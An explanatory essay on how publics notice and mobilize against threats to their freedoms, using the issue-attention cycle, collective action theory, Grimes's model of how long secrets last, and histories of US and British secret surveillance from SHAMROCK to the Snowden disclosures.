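# How fast publics notice and mobilize against new threats to their freedoms

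## Measuring how fast a public responds

Political scientists, historians and psychologists study how citizens find out that a government, a company or a faction has begun to restrict their freedoms, what makes them object, and what it takes to get the restriction lifted. The speed of the public's response matters more now because AI systems may let a small group watch and coerce a population with few human helpers, and such a group could secure its position before the public began to act.

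### Four delays

A public's response can be divided into four intervals. Their names are working labels for comparing the historical cases that follow, not established terms in political science.

| Delay | Runs from | Runs until |
|---|---|---|
| Concealment delay | the start of a practice | its exposure to the public |
| Recognition delay | exposure | the point at which a large part of the public knows of the practice and sees it as a threat |
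| Mobilization delay | recognition | joint action by protest, boycott, lawsuit or vote |
| Correction delay | joint action | the end or limitation of the practice |

Suppose a city police force starts buying records of residents' phone locations in January 2020, and a newspaper reveals the purchases in January 2022. The concealment delay is two years. By June 2022, polls show most residents know about the purchases and object to them, so the recognition delay is five months. But a civil liberties group sues in February 2022, so mobilization begins while recognition is still under way. Correction then stalls because the court takes three years to rule. If the police meanwhile switch to a supplier nobody has heard of, a new concealment delay starts before the old correction delay has ended.

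Adding the four figures would therefore misstate the total. A response can also stop for good at any point. Some intervals are easier to date than others. Newspapers and court files give the day of an exposure or a lawsuit, but only surveys can show when a large part of the public came to see a threat, and pollsters seldom ask about a practice before it is news. People may also be slow to recognize a threat that feels far off or unlikely, a quality psychologists call psychological distance.

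### The issue-attention cycle

People eventually lose interest in a problem they have recognized. The best-known account of how this happens is *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), which the American economist Anthony Downs published soon after the first Earth Day. He argued that public alarm about a domestic crisis follows a cycle of rising interest and growing boredom, rather than changes in real conditions. He called this the issue-attention cycle and described five stages that almost always come in the same order.

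In the pre-problem stage, a bad condition exists and some experts or interest groups may already be worried, but most people pay it no attention. Downs thought conditions are usually far worse at this point than by the time the public takes an interest, and gave racism, poverty and malnutrition in the United States as examples.

The next stage is alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm. A dramatic series of events, such as the urban riots of 1965 to 1967, makes the public both aware of the problem and confident that society can solve it soon. Downs attributed this confidence to an American habit of seeing obstacles to progress as external to the structure of society, and therefore believing that enough effort will remove them.

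In the third stage, people realize that solving the problem would take both a great deal of money and sacrifices by large groups who benefit from the arrangements that cause it. Cars produce smog and congestion, for instance, but millions of Americans went on buying them because they liked being able to get around.

This realization gradually leads to the fourth stage, a slow decline in interest. Some people get discouraged, some find the subject threatening and push it out of their minds, and others get bored. By then the public has usually become alarmed about a newer problem. In the post-problem stage, the old issue remains in what Downs called "a twilight realm of lesser attention", and interest in it occasionally revives.

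Downs gave no durations for the stages and wrote that they vary with the issue, so the cycle cannot predict how many months a public will stay alert. But it does imply that people who want a practice stopped have to act, and preferably win, before interest wanes.

Only some problems go through the cycle, and they share three characteristics to some degree. First, most people suffer from the problem much less than a minority does, and Downs put that minority at usually under 15 percent of the population. Second, the suffering comes from social arrangements that significantly benefit a majority or a powerful minority. Third, the problem is not intrinsically exciting, or no longer is. According to Downs, interest in the troubles of American cities dropped sharply once riots were no longer on television every night.

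Many threats to civil liberties fit this description. A surveillance programme may visibly harm only a few journalists, activists or members of a minority. The agencies that run it benefit, as do voters who believe it keeps them safe, and a database gives television crews nothing to film. The description fits poorly, though, in what happens after the public loses interest. Poverty and smog existed long before the public noticed them, and when attention faded, the public was roughly where it had started. A government still gathering power can use the lull to make the next protest harder.

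Simonpoli (2023), in a study guide on a London School of Economics blog, applied the stages to the protests that followed the murder of George Floyd in May 2020. Demonstrations spread around the world almost immediately, but discussion on social media died down within months. Nearly three years later, correction had hardly begun, and the rate of fatal police shootings was 6 per million for Black Americans and 2.4 per million for white Americans. The guide illustrates the cycle but does not test it, because Simonpoli chose cases in which interest had visibly faded and did not measure attention.

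### Tests of the cycle

Downs's cycle is a claim about salience, the weight people give an issue relative to other issues. Salience is distinct from opinion, so a voter may strongly oppose warrantless wiretapping but never think of it when choosing a candidate. Gupta and Jenkins-Smith (2015) counted three sets of propositions in Downs's model, and the five stages are the first and most recognized set.

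Downs relied on his own impressions, without measurements. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, looked for the cycle in the organization of the US federal government. They compiled 2,071 organizational changes between March 1933 and July 1982 from the official government manual, and coded each as a founding, a replacement, or an abolition. They preferred organizations to budgets as a sign of political attention because somebody has to decide to create or replace an agency, whereas a budget can grow through inertia. They admitted the measure was imperfect because a government can reorganize its offices without changing policy, or change policy inside an office that keeps its name.

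Almost every policy area had at least one clear peak decade. Two thirds of the changes in environmental organizations fell in the 1970s, which Peters and Hogwood extended to mid-1982. Natural resources was the least concentrated area, with 29 percent of its changes in that same period.

In defense, international affairs, welfare, education and transportation, activity was on average 66 percent higher after the peak decade than before it. This supports Downs's view that agencies founded during an alarm tend to outlive it. His example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, which was set up for the War on Poverty and was still running after poverty had ceased to be a central public issue. The 66 percent figure deserves caution, however. In the figures that Peters and Hogwood printed, education peaked in the 1970s, so there is no later decade to compare. The five areas also leave out housing,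 which peaked in the 1940s and had about the same level of activity afterwards as before.

Peters and Hogwood then compared these peaks with public opinion, using 79 Gallup polls from 1935 to 1981 that asked Americans to name the most important problem facing the country. In seven of the twelve policy areas that respondents mentioned, organizational activity peaked in the same decade as public concern. In four areas it peaked in the following decade, and in social welfare it peaked a decade earlier. Government seems to move with the public or somewhat behind it. Peters and Hogwood called the finding tentative. It is also far too coarse for timing a correction delay, because two events in the same decade may be a month or nine years apart. They also warned that war and the economy dominate the answers, so people may leave out lesser issues they do care about. Threats to privacy could easily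 be among the issues left out.

The evidence from other countries is thinner. In Canada, data on nuclear energy and acid rain from 1977 to 1992 gave little support to the cycle, but political scientists have disagreed about whether the data and the statistics were good enough to settle the matter.

This work's point about institutions has held up best. Peters and Hogwood noticed that Downs never made clear whether government acts before or after people realize the cost of a solution. The order matters a lot because if a legislature acts while the public is still enthusiastic, it creates programmes and agencies whose employees and clients have jobs and benefits to lose, and who will resist abolition when the public has moved on. A court, an inspector or a reporting duty created at the height of an alarm about surveillance can therefore keep working when few people are paying attention. Unfortunately,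 so can security agencies and emergency powers, which also tend to date from moments of alarm.

### The collective action problem

Even a public that stays attentive may not act. The American economist Mancur Olson explained why in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). When a joint effort benefits everyone, each person gains whether or not they helped. Each therefore has a reason to leave the work to others, and too few join.

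Suppose 10,000 residents would each pay $200 to end the invented police programme described earlier. Ending it would then be worth $2 million to them in total. A lawsuit would cost $500,000, or $50 each, so if everyone paid and the suit succeeded, each resident would be $150 better off. But if one resident's $50 raises the chance of winning by only one in 10,000, her expected benefit from contributing is two cents. She keeps her money, her neighbours reason the same way, and the programme continues. The company that sells the location data would keep the whole benefit of winning, so if the contract is worth $600,000 a year to it, spending $100,000 on lawyers is an easy decision.

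Olson concluded that small groups with large individual stakes organize more readily than large groups with small ones. A large group usually needs something extra, such as compulsion or a benefit reserved for members. His argument helps explain why Downs's powerful minorities so often keep their advantages. They are already organized, while the people who would gain from a change still have to organize.

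The calculation doesn't fully explain participation, since people vote, march and donate in large numbers, many of them out of anger, duty or loyalty to friends. The calculation also changes as others join. In a street protest, the risk to each person falls as the crowd grows, so a few early protesters can lead many others to join. Still, Olson's argument explains delay well. Someone has to do the work of organizing before most people will find it worthwhile to take part, and a public that already has civil liberties groups with paid lawyers has done some of that work.

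### Faster attention

Social media have made it easier to spread the news of a threat, but may also have shortened how long people pay attention to it. In *Accelerating dynamics of collective attention*, Lorenz-Spreen, Mønsted and colleagues (2019) used a collection of about 43 billion tweets from 2013 to 2016 to track the 50 most used hashtags in every hour. In 2013, 25,031 different hashtags passed through this top group, for an average stay of 17.5 hours each. In 2016, 36,703 passed through, and the average stay was 11.9 hours, about a third shorter. Hashtags also rose to their peaks and fell from them more steeply, while the average height of the peaks hardly changed.

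The researchers repeated the analysis on phrases in a hundred years of books, four decades of cinema ticket sales, Google searches and Reddit comments, and found steeper rises and falls in these too. But visits to Wikipedia pages and citations of scientific papers showed negligible acceleration, possibly because popularity matters less where people are looking for knowledge.

To explain the pattern, Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues built a model of topics that compete for a limited supply of attention. In slightly simplified notation, the volume L of content on one topic changes according to

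dL/dt = p L (1 − qY/K − cS)

Here p is the rate at which people produce new content and q the rate at which they consume it. Y is the amount of recent content on the same topic, with older content counting for less. S is the volume of content on all other topics, c is how strongly topics compete, and K is a constant that limits growth. Y is small for a new topic, so the topic grows quickly as people imitate one another. As Y increases, people tire of the topic, it declines, and other topics replace it.

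For a single topic without competitors or forgetting, the height of the peak depends only on the ratio of p to q and the constant K. If both rates rise by a third, the peak stays the same height, but attention rises and falls faster. The topic's total attention over its lifetime is 2K/q, so it falls by a quarter. In the full model, changing only the shared value of the two rates reproduced the shifts in the Twitter data. That makes a growing flow of content a plausible cause, but it doesn't rule out others, such as changes in how Twitter selected posts for its users.

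A hashtag's time in the top 50 does not show how long a political issue lasts, because the issue can continue under a new hashtag after the old one drops out. None of the data are from after 2018. In a press release carried by the Bernstein Network, a German research network in computational neuroscience, one of the researchers stressed that the results support a claim only about collective attention and that effects on individuals remain to be studied.

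Fast attention can shorten the recognition delay, since news of an exposed programme can now reach most of a country within a day. The later delays depend on slower processes. Lawyers need weeks or months to prepare a case, courts and legislatures follow their own schedules, and an election may be years away. March organizers have to find people, money and a route, and fast attention leaves them less time to do it before their supporters turn to something else.

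Competition between topics can also weaken a public's response just when a decision is being made. An article in ScienceNordic, a Nordic science news site, describes the Danish parliament's passage of a controversial finance bill in December 2018. The day before, a two-year-old quarrel over a song had resurfaced in the media. Politicians and citizens shared it eagerly, and reactions to the bill were subdued. This is a single anecdote, and nobody knows how strong the reaction would otherwise have been. Still, a distraction of one or two days can be enough to mute opposition if it falls on the day of the vote. A short burst of public attention is most useful when an organization already has a complaint drafted or members it can mobilize.

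## Secret state surveillance, 1945–2013: how long it stayed hidden

People cannot oppose a practice they have never heard of, even if they have lawyers and organizers in place. Secret government surveillance is a good case for measuring the concealment delay, because official inquiries, court records and leaked documents often show both when a program began and when the public learned of it.

Six programs in the United States and Britain suggest how much the time to exposure varied. SHAMROCK copied international telegrams for the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency that intercepts communications. COINTELPRO was an FBI campaign to disrupt political groups. After the attacks of September 2001, the NSA began wiretapping some Americans' international calls and emails without warrants. It also began collecting records of who phoned whom across the country. Through PRISM, it obtained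 emails and other data from American internet companies. Britain's agencies collected phone and internet records in bulk under the Telecommunications Act 1984. Two programs have two exposure dates because the first reports left most of the practice unknown or unproven.

| Program | Start | Exposure | Means of exposure | Time hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAMROCK | August 1945 | July 1975 | Press reports during a Senate inquiry | 30 years |
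| COINTELPRO | 1956 | 1971 (little more than the name); December 1973 | Burglary; then a reporter's lawsuit | 15 years; 17 years |
| Warrantless wiretapping | October 2001 | December 2005 | Officials who spoke to the New York Times | 4 years 2 months |
| US phone records | October 2001 | May 2006 (unconfirmed); June 2013 | Anonymous sources; then a leaked court order | 4 years 7 months; 11 years 8 months |
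| PRISM | September 2007 | June 2013 | Leaked documents | 5 years 9 months |
| British bulk collection | 1998 | November 2015 | Government admission | 17 years |

The table is not evidence that secrets now come out faster. A program that began in 2007 appears in it only if it has already been exposed, so any that are still secret are missing. Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, also exposed PRISM and the phone records program in the same week, so they are not independent cases.

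The British case shows that ministers can use a public law in secret. Section 94 of the 1984 Act let ministers give telecommunications companies directions in the interests of national security, but nothing in it suggested that they were ordering regular deliveries of data on the "who, when, where and how" of people's communications. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal's *Privacy International and Secretary of State for Foreign and Commonwealth Affairs* (2016) dates the first directions for GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, to 1998, with regular ones from 2001 and others for MI5, the domestic agency, from 2005. Successive ministers approved the directions, and a parliamentary oversight committee learned of them before the public did. The government admitted the practice on 4 November 2015, when it presented a bill on surveillance powers. Two months earlier, the campaign group Privacy International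 had added the use of section 94 to a lawsuit. The tribunal later found breaches of the European Convention on Human Rights that had lasted up to 17 years, according to The National Law Review.

### How SHAMROCK lasted thirty years

During the Second World War, American military censors could read all international telegrams. In August 1945 the Army asked three telegraph companies to keep handing over copies in peacetime. The companies' lawyers advised them to refuse, but the executives agreed on condition that the Attorney General would protect them. The NSA inherited the arrangement, known as SHAMROCK, when President Truman created the agency in 1952. In the program's last years, NSA analysts reviewed about 150,000 telegrams a month. That figure comes from *National Security Agency Surveillance Affecting Americans*, a report by the Senate committee that Frank Church chaired in 1975 and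 1976. The committee thought SHAMROCK was probably the largest government interception program ever to affect Americans.

Few people had to keep the secret. According to a 1946 Army letter, two or three people in each of two companies knew. In *Recollections from the Church Committee's Investigation of NSA*, Snider (1999) recalls investigating the program as a lawyer on the committee's staff. Louis Tordella, the NSA's former deputy director, told him that many employees were aware of SHAMROCK, but that a single lower-level manager had run it from 1952 to 1970, followed by one successor. A courier took the train to New York every day and brought back the tapes. Tordella said that he sometimes heard nothing about the program for years and that, as far as he knew, no president after Truman had been aware of it.

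Snider had great trouble finding the program, even with the Senate's powers behind him. Congress's research service could give him only a paragraph from a government manual and an inaccurate magazine article, and retired NSA employees complained to him about parking spaces. The breakthrough came in May 1975, from about 800 pages of CIA employees' recollections of possible abuses, which the CIA had compiled. One passage mentioned a New York office where the NSA copied telegrams. The NSA put off Snider's questions for months and agreed to brief him only after newspapers had published parts of the story in July and August.

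President Ford telephoned committee members to ask them not to publish. They voted to publish anyway, largely along party lines, and Church read the report aloud in a public session on 6 November 1975. In March 1976, after the committee's investigation had closed, the Defense Department told it that an NSA employee had found a file on how the program began. An inquiry that depends on an agency to search its own records may therefore miss a good deal, even when the agency says it has handed over everything.

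### From a burglary to a law

The FBI told even its own staff about COINTELPRO only on a "need-to-know" basis. The Church Committee's *COINTELPRO* (1976) counted 2,370 approved actions between 1956 and 1971. The FBI first targeted the Communist Party, and later added socialists, white supremacists, black organizations and the student left. Agents sent anonymous letters accusing activists of infidelity, falsely labelled group members as informers, and contacted employers to get people fired. Some attorneys general and presidential advisers received hints about two of the five programs, but the committee found no record that any of them asked for more information.

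Outsiders calling themselves the Citizens' Commission to Investigate the FBI exposed this secret. On the night of 8 March 1971, they broke into the bureau's small office in Media, Pennsylvania, with a crowbar and a lock pick, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Burglars who embarrassed FBI in unsolved document heist come forward*. The eight burglars took about 1,000 documents, as WHYY's *After exposing FBI's agenda against left in '71, burglars leave the shadows* recounts, and sent files to journalists. One memo, quoted in a New York Times article that Films For Action (2014) reposted, recommended more interviews with activists to convince them "there is an F.B.I. agent behind every mailbox". The FBI never caught the burglars, who kept their identities secret until 2014.

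At first, Betty Medsger of the Washington Post was the only one of the journalists to publish the files, according to Privacy SOS, a civil liberties site. The journalist Seth Rosenfeld, in remarks reported by KQED, recalled that the reaction was strong initially and then slowed down. The most important document was an easily overlooked routing slip from 1968. It bore the word "Cointelpro", which neither the burglars nor the reporters understood.

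Carl Stern, who covered the Justice Department for NBC, asked officials what the word meant, but nobody would tell him. NBC News Clone's *NBC Reporter Recalls Exposing FBI Spying*, a rewritten copy of an NBC article, dates the FBI's written refusal to September 1972. The acting director told Stern that the operation was highly sensitive and had ended, and that disclosing more would harm national security. Stern sued under the Freedom of Information Act, won, and broke the story on 6 December 1973, a date that Columbia Journalism School's *1973* confirms. He explained the word on the evening news two years and nine months after it surfaced in a stolen file.

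Congress acted only after another disclosure, in December 1974, when Seymour Hersh reported in the New York Times that the CIA had spied on Americans at home. His article led to a presidential commission and two congressional inquiries, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *CI in the Turbulent 1960s and 1970s*. The Senate voted 82 to 4 on 27 January 1975 to set up the Church Committee, which published its final reports in April 1976. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of October 1978 required the government to get a warrant from a special court before wiretapping people in the United States for foreign intelligence.

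That was seven years and seven months after the burglary, but the burglary was only one cause. Christopher Pyle, a former Army intelligence officer, had already revealed in January 1970 that the Army was spying on civilians. Watergate had made Congress much less willing to trust the executive branch, and Snider found SHAMROCK through the CIA's papers. Still, Athan Theoharis, a historian of the FBI, told NBC that the reforms might never have happened without the burglars and Stern.

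The four delays didn't always run in sequence here. J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI's director, formally ended COINTELPRO within weeks of the burglary, more than two years before the public knew what it was. The Secretary of Defense stopped SHAMROCK in May 1975, two months before the first press reports. An NSA official told Snider that the main reason was the program's low value, but given the timing, fear of exposure may also have contributed. The Church Committee found that agencies had ended many abusive operations only after exposure or the threat of it. So fear of publicity can lead officials to stop a program before anyone protests. But officials can also restart a program they ended in secret, and it took public exposure to produce a law that bound their successors as well.

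### The story the New York Times held

The 1978 law outlasted the alarm that led to it. It had governed intelligence wiretaps for 23 years when President George W. Bush secretly bypassed it in October 2001. He authorized the NSA to intercept international calls and emails of people in the United States without a warrant if the agency suspected that one party had links to terrorism.

James Risen and Eric Lichtblau of the New York Times learned about the program in 2004. One of their sources was Thomas Tamm, a Justice Department lawyer who called the paper from a pay phone. The reporters had a draft by October, shortly before the presidential election. Administration officials told the editors that publication would alert terrorists and that everyone involved was satisfied the program was legal. Bill Keller, the executive editor, decided not to publish.

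During the following year, Risen planned to reveal the program in a book due out in January 2006, and further reporting showed that people inside the government had serious doubts about its legality. Bush summoned the publisher and editors to the White House in December 2005 to argue against publication once more. The paper ran the story on 16 December and told readers that it had waited a year. Its public editor, Byron Calame, established the following summer that a draft had been ready before the election.

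The delay in publishing the story accounted for about 14 of the 50 months the program stayed hidden. It also covered the November 2004 election, the only time in those years when voters nationwide could have responded directly to a president's decision. Nobody can know whether the story would have changed the result, but even a short delay that runs past election day can leave the public waiting four years for the next presidential election.

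The response began quickly once the story was published. Bush confirmed and defended the program the next day, and the American Civil Liberties Union sued a month later. A federal judge ruled against the government in August 2006, but an appeals court threw out the case in 2007 because the plaintiffs couldn't prove that the NSA had intercepted their own communications. By then the administration had moved the program under the special court's supervision. In July 2008 Congress passed a law that shielded the telephone companies from lawsuits over their part in the program. Section 702 of the law allows the NSA to collect foreigners' communications, including those with Americans, without individual warrants. Congress had restricted surveillance after the exposures of the 1970s, but this time it authorized much of what the newspaper had revealed.

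### Reports that changed little

The NSA's phone records program continued in secret even after a national newspaper reported it. On 11 May 2006 USA Today reported on its front page that the NSA was collecting the call records of tens of millions of Americans with the help of AT&T, Verizon and BellSouth. The description was broadly right. Thirteen days later the special court secretly approved the program under the Patriot Act, giving it a firmer legal basis than before.

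One reason was a lack of proof, since people who wanted to mobilize had no document to show a court. BellSouth and Verizon denied the report, and at the end of June USA Today said it could not confirm that the two companies took part in the program. The government would neither confirm nor deny that the program existed. In July a federal judge in Chicago dismissed a suit over the records because the case would have required disclosing state secrets.

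Public opinion was also divided. In a Washington Post-ABC News poll taken on the night of the report, 63 percent of respondents called the program an acceptable way to investigate terrorism. A USA Today/Gallup poll a day or two later found 51 percent against it. Many people had evidently heard of the practice, but no settled majority saw it as a threat, so the recognition delay had not ended.

Individual insiders had even less success. Mark Klein, a retired AT&T technician, came forward in early 2006 with company documents about a secret room in San Francisco where the NSA could copy internet traffic. He had better evidence than most, and it became the core of a lawsuit by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. A judge dismissed the suit in 2009 because Congress had granted the companies immunity.

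William Binney, a senior NSA mathematician, retired in October 2001 over the agency's new surveillance. He and several colleagues complained to the Pentagon's inspector general in 2002, mainly about waste in a related NSA project, and FBI agents searched their homes in 2007. When Binney described mass collection to journalists in 2011 and 2012, he had no documents to support his account. Thomas Drake, another NSA official, gave information to the Baltimore Sun and was charged under the Espionage Act. Prosecutors dropped those charges in 2011 in return for a guilty plea to a misdemeanor.

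Higher-ranking officials were not necessarily more willing to go public. In March 2004 the deputy attorney general, James Comey, and the director of the FBI prepared to resign over part of the surveillance program, but stayed after President Bush made changes to it. Comey gave the first full public account of the dispute three years later. In 2011 Senators Ron Wyden and Mark Udall warned that Americans would be shocked to learn how the government had secretly interpreted the Patriot Act, but secrecy rules stopped them from explaining further.

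These insiders' warnings were public, or at least on record, years before June 2013, so it makes sense to distinguish a leak from an exposure. Documents made the difference because they were much harder for the government to deny. The earlier warnings probably helped by preparing journalists and lawyers to understand the documents, though it is hard to say how much.

### Grimes's model of how long secrets last

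*On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) gives a formula for how a secret becomes more likely to leak as more people know it. Grimes, a physicist at Oxford, wanted to show that a faked moon landing or a worldwide climate hoax would have come out long ago. His model is useful for studying surveillance because he took his lowest estimate of the leak rate from PRISM.

Suppose N people know a secret and each has a small chance p of fatally exposing it in any one year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so is

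φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Grimes treated φ as the yearly rate at which exposures occur. If N stays the same, the chance L that the secret has come out within t years is

L = 1 − e^(−φt)

To estimate p, he used three scandals and assumed that each came out when its chance of exposure had reached at least one half. This gives a minimum p of 1 − (1 − ln 2/t)^(1/N).

| Scandal | Assumed insiders | Years hidden | Estimated p per year |
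|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 in a million |
| Tuskegee syphilis study | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 in a million |
| FBI forensic testing | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

In the Tuskegee study, US health officials withheld penicillin from black men with syphilis. In the FBI forensics scandal, laboratory staff gave misleading evidence in criminal trials. Grimes used the lowest of the three figures, about four exposures per million insiders a year, because he preferred to overestimate how long conspirators could keep a secret.

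With 30,000 insiders (φ = 0.1155), the chance of exposure is about 11 percent in a single year and more than two thirds over ten years. With 100 insiders (φ = 0.000409), it is about 0.04 percent in a single year and 0.4 percent over ten years, and would take about 1,700 years to reach 50 percent. If AI systems could replace most of the staff a surveillance program needs, far fewer people would be able to expose it.

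The original paper contained a mathematical error. Grimes multiplied φ by t even where the number of insiders changed over time, but this is valid only if φ is constant. As a result, his curve for 5,000 aging conspirators reached a 38 percent chance of exposure after 29 years and then fell as they died, which can't be right because a secret that has come out does not become secret again. An anonymous reader, nmrqip, pointed out the error three days after publication in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* (2016). In a published *Correction* (2016), Grimes replaced φt with the integral of φ over time, and all the curves now rise. Results for a constant number of insiders, including the comparison of 30,000 with 100, did not change.

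### Weaknesses of the model

Grimes derived p from a secret that he assumed 30,000 people had kept for six years, so the model necessarily gives a group of that size an even chance of exposure after six years. The 11 percent figure is therefore not an independent prediction. The calculation for 100 people does extrapolate beyond that case, but its result depends heavily on which scandal supplies p. With the rate from the FBI laboratory scandal, 100 insiders have a 2.4 percent chance of exposure each year and reach an even chance after about 29 years, rather than 1,700.

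The number of insiders is also doubtful. The 30,000 in the PRISM case is the NSA's total staff, and Grimes acknowledged that far fewer probably knew about the program. If 1,000 did, p would be 30 times higher. He accepted this error because it favors the conspirators, which is sensible when arguing that big hoaxes fail. But it makes small groups look safer than they are, so his estimate is a poor guide to how long a small group could hide something.

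Selection bias, by contrast, may make p too high for secrets in general, because the sample of three scandals could include only secrets that came out. Grimes recognized this problem too, but thought his other assumptions were cautious enough to outweigh it. Nobody can check this without knowing how many secrets are still hidden. Grimes also claims more in his abstract than his chosen rate supports. He writes that conspiracies of 1,000 or more people quickly become untenable, but at four exposures per million insiders a year, a conspiracy of 1,000 would have only a 4 percent chance of exposure in ten years.

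If 100 people knew enough to reveal SHAMROCK, the chance of it coming out within 30 years would be about 1 percent at the PRISM rate and about 52 percent at the FBI laboratory rate. The model fits almost any history if both rates are allowed. Grimes also counted only exposure by the conspirators themselves, which leaves out how SHAMROCK was found. Another agency's papers and a Senate inquiry exposed SHAMROCK, burglars and a lawsuit exposed COINTELPRO, and a government admission exposed the British program. Only the other three programs were exposed by insiders, the one route the model covers.

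Finally, the model treats all insiders as alike. If 99 of 100 insiders would never talk and the remaining one has a 5 percent chance each year of taking documents to a newspaper, the group's yearly risk is 5 percent, more than a hundred times the model's figure. It drops to zero if that one person is transferred. Leaders who can choose loyal insiders, or keep documents away from doubtful ones, can therefore protect a secret far better than the number of insiders suggests. Secrets with unreliable insiders also tend to come out early, so a secret that has lasted ten years is more likely to have reliable insiders, and it is less likely to come out in its eleventh year than it was in its first.

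## The Snowden disclosures and their aftermath

A single insider ended the secrecy of both the phone records program and PRISM by leaking documents. On 5 June 2013 the Guardian, a British newspaper, published a secret court order that required Verizon to give the NSA daily records of its customers' calls. The Guardian and the Washington Post described PRISM the next day, and on 9 June Edward Snowden identified himself as their source.

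The NSA collected phone records under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, while PRISM relied on Section 702, the 2008 law on foreigners' communications. Congress ended the bulk collection of phone records within two and a half years of the exposure. Collection under Section 702 has continued for more than thirteen years since the exposure, even though Congress let the law lapse in June 2026.

### The end of bulk phone records

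The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued on 11 June, six days after the first story. Earlier lawsuits had failed because the plaintiffs couldn't prove that the NSA had their data. But the ACLU was a Verizon customer and could now show a judge the leaked order.

The House of Representatives acted almost as quickly. On 24 July, seven weeks after the first story, it voted on an amendment by Justin Amash, a Michigan Republican, that would have cut off funding for bulk collection. It failed by 205 votes to 217, with 94 Republicans and 111 Democrats in favor. Seven switched votes would have reversed the result, though the Senate and the president would still have had to agree.

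Street protest was slower and fairly small, with a few thousand people rallying in Washington on 26 October. On 11 February 2014, thousands of websites used banners to ask visitors to call or email Congress. Activists and internet companies had used a similar method against a copyright bill in January 2012, and congressional leaders had shelved that bill within days. The 2014 protest had no comparable result. One likely reason is that ending an existing program usually takes a new law, whereas Congress can drop a bill by doing nothing.

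The new law took almost sixteen more months. In November 2014 a reform bill fell two votes short of the 60 it needed in the Senate. On 7 May 2015 a federal appeals court in New York ruled in the ACLU's case that the Patriot Act had never authorized bulk collection. The judges didn't order the NSA to stop, because section 215 was about to expire and Congress was already debating its replacement. Mitch McConnell, the Senate's Republican leader, tried to renew the section unchanged but didn't have the votes. The section lapsed on 1 June. The next day the Senate passed the USA Freedom Act by 67 votes to 32, and President Obama signed it.

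The act left the records with the phone companies. The NSA could obtain them only with a court's approval and only for a specific search term, such as a phone number. Bulk collection stopped on 29 November 2015, after a six-month transition.

| Delay | Measured between | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Concealment | October 2001 and the first Guardian story | 11 years 8 months |
| Recognition | The first story and a poll with majority disapproval (January 2014) | About 7 months |
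| Mobilization | The first story and the ACLU lawsuit; the House vote; the Washington rally | 6 days; 7 weeks; 20 weeks |
| Correction | The lawsuit and the USA Freedom Act; the end of bulk collection | Just under 2 years; about 2 years 6 months |

The table measures the time to mobilization from exposure rather than from recognition, because the lawsuit and the House vote came months before a majority disapproved. An organization with its own lawyers can begin without majority support. The recognition figure is the least certain of the four. If half the public counts as a large part of it, recognition took only days.

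### Opinion of the leaks and of the programs

Pew Research Center's *How Americans have viewed government surveillance and privacy since Snowden leaks* (2018) reports that 49 percent of Americans polled days after the first stories said the release of the classified information served the public interest, while 44 percent said it harmed it. Yet 54 percent also wanted the government to prosecute whoever was responsible.

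By the autumn, opinion had turned against the leaks. *Snowden leaks seen as harming the public interest* (Drake, 2013) reports that in a survey from 30 October to 6 November, 34 percent said the leaks had served the public interest and 55 percent said they had harmed it. Republicans aligned with the Tea Party, a movement hostile to federal power, were the exception and split 45 to 43. Other Republicans saw the leaks as harmful by two to one. In January 2014 the public was about evenly divided again.

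Opinion of the programs moved more steadily. In Pew's polls, disapproval of the government's collection of phone and internet data to fight terrorism rose from 47 percent in June 2013 to 53 percent in January 2014, and approval fell from 48 percent to 40 percent. Many people evidently disliked both the programs and the way they had found out about them, so views of Snowden are a poor measure of whether the public recognized a threat.

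The answers also depended on how a question described the surveillance. In June 2013, 56 percent found it acceptable for the NSA to use secret court orders to track the call records of millions of Americans to investigate terrorism. But in a Pew Research Center survey in late 2014 and early 2015, 57 percent found it unacceptable for the government to monitor US citizens' communications, while 82 percent accepted the monitoring of suspected terrorists. Both descriptions fit the phone records program, which collected ordinary citizens' records to find terrorists.

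Democrats had meanwhile become more accepting of NSA surveillance than Republicans. In January 2006, under President Bush, 75 percent of Republicans and 37 percent of Democrats called the agency's warrantless wiretapping acceptable. In June 2013, under President Obama, 52 percent of Republicans and 64 percent of Democrats called its tracking of phone records acceptable. The national figure rose only slightly, from 51 to 56 percent.

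The two polls asked different questions. In 2006 pollsters asked about listening to the calls and reading the emails of people suspected of involvement with terrorism, without court approval. In 2013 they asked about court orders for the call records of millions. A Democrat who cared most about judicial approval could consistently have answered no and then yes, and a Republican who objected only to mass collection could have answered yes and then no. But the wording alone is unlikely to have moved each party toward the side that suited its view of the president, so partisanship probably explains much of the change. If so, a movement against surveillance can lose many of its supporters when their party takes office.

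### Changes in behavior

Some people tried to protect themselves. In Pew Research Center's survey of late 2014 and early 2015, 87 percent of American adults had heard at least something about the surveillance programs. Of these, 25 percent said they had changed their use of technology "a great deal" or "somewhat", and 34 percent (about 30 percent of all adults) had taken at least one step to hide information from the government.

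Most of these steps were modest, such as changing the privacy settings on a social media account, which does little against an agency that can demand data from the company. Only 2 percent of the people who had heard of the programs used email encryption, and 54 percent thought it would be difficult to find tools that would give them more privacy. About half of adults worried about the surveillance programs in general, but only about four in ten worried about government monitoring of their own emails or searches.

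Survey answers like these depend on what people remember and choose to report. Jonathon Penney, a legal scholar, used traffic data instead. In *Chilling Effects* (2016), he counted monthly views of 48 English Wikipedia articles from January 2012 to August 2014. He took the articles' terrorism-related topics, such as al-Qaeda, dirty bombs and jihad, from a list of keywords that the Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media. He then ran an interrupted time series analysis, which fits a trend to the months before an event and tests whether the level or slope changes afterwards.

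Views had risen to about 3.0 million a month just before the disclosures. Within two months they fell to about 2.2 million, a drop of roughly a quarter, and they were still below 2.5 million fourteen months later. Penney found a much smaller decline for articles about American security agencies, which readers would presumably consider safer.

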